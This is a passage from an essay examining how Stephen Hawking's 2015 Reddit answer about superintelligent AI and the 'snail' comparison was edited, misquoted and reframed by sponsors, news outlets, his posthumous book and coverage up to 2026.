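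Kelly asked why the limit of intelligence could not be us, given that everything else in the physical world seems to be finite. It could be, but a finite limit could also be far above us, and it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped at the maximum. Chalmers also thinks human brains are unlikely to be close to what physics allows. A commenter on the LessWrong post *superintelligence is not omniscience* imagined an AI that could do the work of 10 trillion unusually smart people, all cooperating and running at 100 times human speed. Such an AI would not know everything, but it would be far more capable than humanity. It is less clear that it would be more *intelligent* in Hawking's sense, because most of its advantage comes from numbers and speed.

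In *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, a chapter of his 2018 book, Hawking explained why he thought computers could surpass us. He saw "no significant difference" between how an earthworm's brain works and how a computer computes, and he believed evolution implies that worm and human brains can't differ qualitatively. He concluded that computers can in principle emulate human intelligence, "or even better it".

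If Hawking was right, snails, people and machines differ in degree, which makes a common scale more plausible. But things that work in the same way can still have very different abilities. A pocket calculator and a laptop both run on transistors, but only the laptop can run a web browser. The argument's last step, that computers could surpass human intelligence, also needs more support. A computer that worked just like a human brain would only equal it, and Chalmers noted that emulating brains more accurately does not by itself produce greater intelligence. The earthworm comparison makes human-level AI more plausible, but it provides little evidence about how far machines could exceed us.

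### Snails and ants

People often confuse the snail comparison with the anthill that Hawking mentioned to the AI teacher. The snails illustrate a gap in ability, while the anthill illustrates a conflict of goals. An engineer far more capable than the ants does them no harm if she wants to keep their anthill dry. Conflicting goals can do harm even between equals, as when two equally clever farmers ruin each other over a river with enough water for only one.

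The gap in intelligence matters once there is a conflict, because the weaker side may be unable to stop the stronger one. But the gap can be much smaller than the one Hawking described and still matter. If one of two neighbouring farmers learns to build a dam, the other can lose all his water, even if the first is only slightly cleverer.

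## How the answer was reported, edited and reused

Several news articles about Hawking's answer relied on the edited version in the sponsors' press release of 8 October 2015. Nokia and WIRED had replaced the Reddit users' questions with shorter ones, split the answer about creatures and creators in two, and left out its middle sentence, which states the condition for his warning.

| Part of the exchange | On Reddit | In the press release |
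|---|---|---|
| First question | Can a creature ever become more intelligent than its creator? | "Is it possible for machines to become smarter than their creators?" |
| First sentence of the answer | Humans are smarter than their ape-like ancestors, and Einstein was smarter than his parents | Unchanged |
| Second question | Where would Hawking draw the line of "It's enough"? | "What if machines become better at designing themselves than humans are?" |
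| Second sentence | The line is where an AI "becomes better than humans at AI design" and can improve itself without human help | Missing |
| Third sentence | "If this happens", an intelligence explosion may follow and end in the snail comparison | Unchanged |

In the press release, "this" refers to a question that no user had asked. It keeps part of Hawking's condition by mentioning machines that are better designers than people, but it doesn't mention an AI improving itself repeatedly or doing so without human help. An AI could be the best designer in a company while the staff still chose its goals and checked its work. The omission matters because Jaffe and Sherburn's extrapolation suggested that a moderate amount of remaining human work could prevent an intelligence explosion.

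The cut was probably innocent, since Hawking's second sentence begins "The line you ask about", which makes no sense without the user's question about a line. But after the edit, what remained of the condition was only in the interviewer's question, so anyone who quoted only Hawking's words would omit it.

The sponsors removed another "if" clause from his answer about mass unemployment. Tegmark's transcript shows that the Reddit answer begins "If machines produce everything we need". Without that clause, his remark about a fully automated economy seems to apply to any robot that takes someone's job.

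They also cut the words "The latter" from the start of his reply to the recent graduate. He had used them to say that he was urging early preparation, not warning about current AI. The cut did little damage, since he argues for starting research at once in the rest of the reply. The World Economic Forum did more damage by keeping the two words but changing the question. In its version, someone asks whether people should watch out for the threats of AI now or "only in the distant future", and Hawking replies "The latter". He appears to advise waiting, but a few sentences later he calls for research to start today.

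### From the press release to the news

The Washington Post obtained some of the answers "ahead of time", Feltman wrote in an article that The Independent also carried. Feltman printed the same nine questions and answers as the press release, with the snail answer split in the same place, and told readers they could see the rest once the answers went live. So some people read the edited version before they could compare it with the original.

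Quartz rejoined the two halves without restoring the sentence between them. Its version goes straight from Einstein and his parents to "If this happens (to AI)", under a new question about what happens when AI can "evolve to become more intelligent". The condition for an intelligence explosion now seems to be that an AI surpasses its ancestors. If those ancestors are earlier AI systems, nearly every new model meets the condition, and an explosion could follow from ordinary progress. If they are the people who built it, the condition is that AI becomes smarter than humans in general, which is still not what Hawking wrote. Quartz also printed his answer about an AI's drive to survive, with a question in the user's own words. Neither is in the press release, so whoever compiled the article had apparently also seen at least part of the Reddit thread.

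CNNMoney used the first of the invented questions and printed only the sentence about ancestors and Einstein from Hawking's answer. Its readers learned that he thought machines could become smarter than their creators, but not how he thought this might happen or how far it might go.

Business Insider printed all three sentences, so its readers could see what "this" meant. The headline drops Hawking's "if" and "may" and has him saying that AI is going to leave us "in the dust". The article's explanation also changes his starting point from an AI that is better than people at AI design to one that reaches human-level intelligence and can then improve itself. Most people aren't good at designing AI, so an AI might be as intelligent as a typical person without being good at it either.

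Mental Floss' *10 Things We Learned From Stephen Hawking's AMA* shortened the answer accurately. Like Quartz, it joined the first and third sentences, but it replaced "this" with "[AI becomes better than humans at AI design]". This version still omits the phrase about human help, but it identifies the right event. CNNMoney used brackets less accurately. Hawking had joked that his PA reminded him that women should remain a mystery, and CNNMoney expanded "PA" to "physician assistant". Mental Floss has "personal assistant", the usual meaning in Britain.

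Quartz reported nine answers from Hawking and CNNMoney reported 11, but both counts may be right. Tegmark's transcript has six answers about AI. Hawking also answered a question about the mystery that intrigued him most, and told a user who remembered watching *Wayne's World 2* with him that he did not remember it, which makes eight. He also named a favourite song, a favourite film and something funny he had seen online. The total is nine if these count as one answer and 11 if they count as three.

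### Ants, women and capitalism

The Independent ran at least three headlines based on the AMA, none of which mentioned snails. It published Feltman's article under a headline about women being "the most intriguing mystery", though Hawking had written only two sentences on the subject, one of them the joke about his PA. CNNMoney led with the same material and opened by calling Hawking a romantic.

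According to the second headline (Griffin, 2015), AI could destroy humanity once it becomes too clever, because "humans will be like ants". In his anthill answer, Hawking said people are in trouble *if* a superintelligence's goals aren't aligned with theirs. The headline omits that condition, implying that cleverness alone is enough. The phrase "will be like ants" also turns something Hawking urged people to avoid into a forecast.

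Further down, Griffin quoted the condition about goals in full, and also the snail comparison. But he introduced the comparison with "If they become that clever", meaning cleverer than their creators. He mentioned machines engineering themselves, though as part of the intelligence explosion rather than its trigger.

The third subject of the headlines was inequality. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking says robots could make us all rich and free* continues "but we're more likely to end up poor and unemployed". Quartz and the World Economic Forum also chose this subject. The Forum's headline, "Technology seems to drive inequality", is the closest to Hawking's text, because he wrote that the trend "seems" to be toward most people ending up poor.

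The boldest headline was HuffPost's *Stephen Hawking Says We Should Really Be Scared Of Capitalism, Not Robots*. HuffPost printed the whole answer, including the opening "if" that the press release lacks, so readers could check the headline against it. Hawking did not use the word "capitalism", though he said the outcome depended on whether the machines' owners share the wealth.

The headline is fair about jobs, since the same machines could lead to shared luxury or to widespread poverty. But Hawking ended the answer by describing technology as "driving ever-increasing inequality", so he also held technology partly responsible. HuffPost also wrote that he had predicted soaring inequality as owners refuse to share their wealth, when he had described a trend "so far" and two possible futures. HuffPost then added the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that the value of capital grows faster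 than the economy, which may well support Hawking's worry but isn't in his answer.

The larger problem is the phrase "not robots", because Hawking was worried about both the machines and their owners. The user had asked only about unemployment, but elsewhere in the AMA Hawking warned about a superintelligence with the wrong goals. That danger doesn't depend on who owns the machine, and could arise even in a society that shared its wealth perfectly.

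HuffPost's reading was repeated after Hawking died in March 2018. Boing Boing's *Stephen Hawking's final words to the internet* presented the unemployment answer under the message that "robots aren't the problem, capitalism is". It blamed "market dynamics" for the owners keeping the wealth, whereas Hawking had blamed lobbying, a political cause. It also called the answer the last message he posted to a public internet forum, but the Reddit moderators had posted it more than two years before his death, on the same day as his answers about snails and his favourite song.

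### An obituary and a posthumous book

When Hawking died, the Daily Dot published an article about the AMA that dated it to 2016. That date is wrong, because the moderators' introduction to the answers survives in an archive entry from 8 October 2015, titled *Science AMA Series* (Hawking, 2023). The citation is dated 2023 because a preprint site posted the archived copy on 17 April 2023, which could lead readers to date Hawking's answers to five years after his death.

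The Daily Dot also gave the snail answer a new condition. In its version, machines could exceed our intelligence by that much "if we're not careful", which suggests that careful people would prevent such a gap. Hawking's condition is about what an AI can do, and even a very careful laboratory could meet it. He wanted people to take care over the goals of such a machine.

Hawking was working on a book when he died, and his family and colleagues completed it from his archive. *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* came out in October 2018, and the snail sentence is in its AI chapter, "Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?" The book combines the second and third sentences of the Reddit answer into one, which begins "When an artificial intelligence (AI) becomes better than humans at AI design" and continues with the phrase about self-improvement without human help. After that, the wording is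 the same as on Reddit, including "may".

This version is better in one respect than what most of the press had. It states the full condition in the same sentence as the snails, so there is no "this" that depends on an earlier sentence an editor might cut. But "if" has become "when", which makes the event sound as though it will happen. Hawking may have made the change himself, or an editor may have made it while joining the sentences.

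The sentence before it strengthens that impression with a forecast that computers will probably become more intelligent than people within a hundred years if they keep doubling their speed and memory every eighteen months. Hawking had made a similar forecast at the Zeitgeist conference in 2015, but he left it out of the snail answer. The forecast covers only computers overtaking people in intelligence. The chapter gives no date for AI becoming better than people at AI design, which is the subject of the next sentence, and even then an explosion only "may" follow. But placed together, the two sentences make it easy to believe that he expected an intelligence explosion within a century.

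The sentence after the snail comparison is also odd: "When that happens", people will need to make sure that computers have goals aligned with ours. Taken literally, this delays the work on goals until an AI is already redesigning itself, or even until the explosion is over. But on Reddit Hawking wanted the research to start long before anyone switched on a human-level machine, and later in the chapter he still writes that "We should plan ahead". The sentence looks like a clumsy join between passages rather than a change of mind.

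Much of the chapter consists of older material. It repeats the anthill analogy from Reddit almost word for word, as well as the argument about particles from the 2014 article in The Independent. It also reuses the BBC interview in a slightly softer form. In 2014 Hawking said that AI would take off on its own, whereas the chapter calls this "the concern". Homunculus' *Hawking's last book* (2026), a review first published in New Scientist, describes the book's editors as "curiously unconcerned" about repetition.

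The same reviewer complained that Hawking's fears about AI call to mind Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. That complaint fits the book better than the AMA, where he rejected the idea that malice was the main risk. The chapter includes the AMA's warning about competence, but it also describes a possible AI with "a will of its own" that conflicts with ours, and it ends with a joke about a computer that declares itself God and fuses its own plug. Someone who reads the snail comparison there could easily connect it with a hostile machine, which nothing in the Reddit answer suggests.

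SuperSummary's study guide to *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, which cites page 184 for the snail comparison, removes more of the caution. According to the guide, humans "will be faced with" such machines as AI gains the ability to improve itself, whereas Hawking wrote "may". The guide also omits the requirement that the AI be better than people at AI design, so a program that can improve itself a little, slowly and with help, would fit its description.

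### The snails and the BBC interview since 2023

Journalists who revive Hawking's warnings about AI tend to quote his December 2014 remark to the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The New York Post ran a story on the remark on 1 May 2023, and the fact-checking site Snopes confirmed that the quote was genuine.

*Stephen Hawking shared final warning for humanity shortly before he died* (Vij, 2024), published by the British entertainment site LADbible, also quotes the snail comparison. It begins with the BBC interview and comes to the book near the end. The quotation omits Hawking's entire condition and starts at "We may face an intelligence explosion", with a capital W, so readers can't tell that anything is missing. Vij introduces it by writing that people who don't stay sharp could end up "as dumb as rocks" next to machines. Hawking didn't make that comparison, and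 his condition has nothing to do with staying sharp, since people could meet it by being extremely good at building AI.

In October 2025 LADbible's *Stephen Hawking's warning about AI before he died* used the same shortened quotation, again alongside the BBC interview. LADbible published it in response to videos that people had made with OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, in which a fake Hawking skateboards in his wheelchair or is attacked by a crocodile. The videos show people misusing a tool that does what they ask, which has little to do with the intelligence explosion in Hawking's answer, where an AI no longer needs people to improve it.

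The September 2026 revival was much more closely connected to the Reddit answer. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), he was worried about recursive self-improvement and accused AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Two days later the post had more than 150 million views, Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune.

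Bored Panda's *Stephen Hawking’s 2014 Warning About AI Resurfaces* built its story on the BBC interview, although Hawking's Reddit answer would have been an obvious text to quote because he named recursive self-improvement there as the point where the situation changes. The interview was a reasonable choice, since Hawking had told the BBC that AI would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate. But in that version he didn't use "may" or specify what the AI must first be able to do.

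Bored Panda also said the book contained a final message urging scientists and governments to control AI development strictly before it surpassed mankind. The AI chapter is milder. It calls for research into keeping AI beneficial and under control, and the only thing it calls for stopping is the arms race in autonomous weapons. Bored Panda described the letter that Hawking and about a thousand researchers signed in the summer of 2015 as a warning to the United Nations about unregulated AI, which seems to be a similar mistake. In October that year, the Reddit moderators described a letter with a thousand signatories, presented at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, that urged a ban on AI weapons.

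LADbible also returned to Hawking that month, in an article that ИноСМИ, a Russian site for translated foreign journalism, published on 26 September as *Угроза для человечества* ("A threat to humanity", 2026). It paraphrases the BBC interview and a later one with WIRED, but doesn't mention the snail comparison. It calls the BBC interview one of Hawking's last, though he lived for more than three years after it, and places the WIRED interview even earlier, though Vij had dated that interview to a year before his death.

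The headline is that Hawking's "prophecy" is starting to come true, but the article is far more careful. According to the article, what people in the industry are now saying doesn't prove that his most alarming scenarios have begun, and there is no evidence that existing systems can redesign themselves without control. In October the Latvian news site nra.lv picked up the story from the Indian broadcaster WION. Its *Stīvena Hokinga pēdējais brīdinājums par mākslīgo intelektu* (2026) paraphrases Hawking as warning that a sufficiently advanced AI could improve itself faster and faster and eventually surpass people, and as urging scientists to align its goals with humanity's interests in good time. The paraphrase keeps a "could" and a version of the condition, so it preserves more of his qualifications than LADbible's word-for-word quotations do.

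The BBC interview has probably been quoted more widely because it is easier to quote. Its best-known sentence makes sense on its own and mentions the end of the human race. The snail sentence needs the one before it, or at least its own first clause, to be understood, and it describes a difference in intelligence without mentioning harm.
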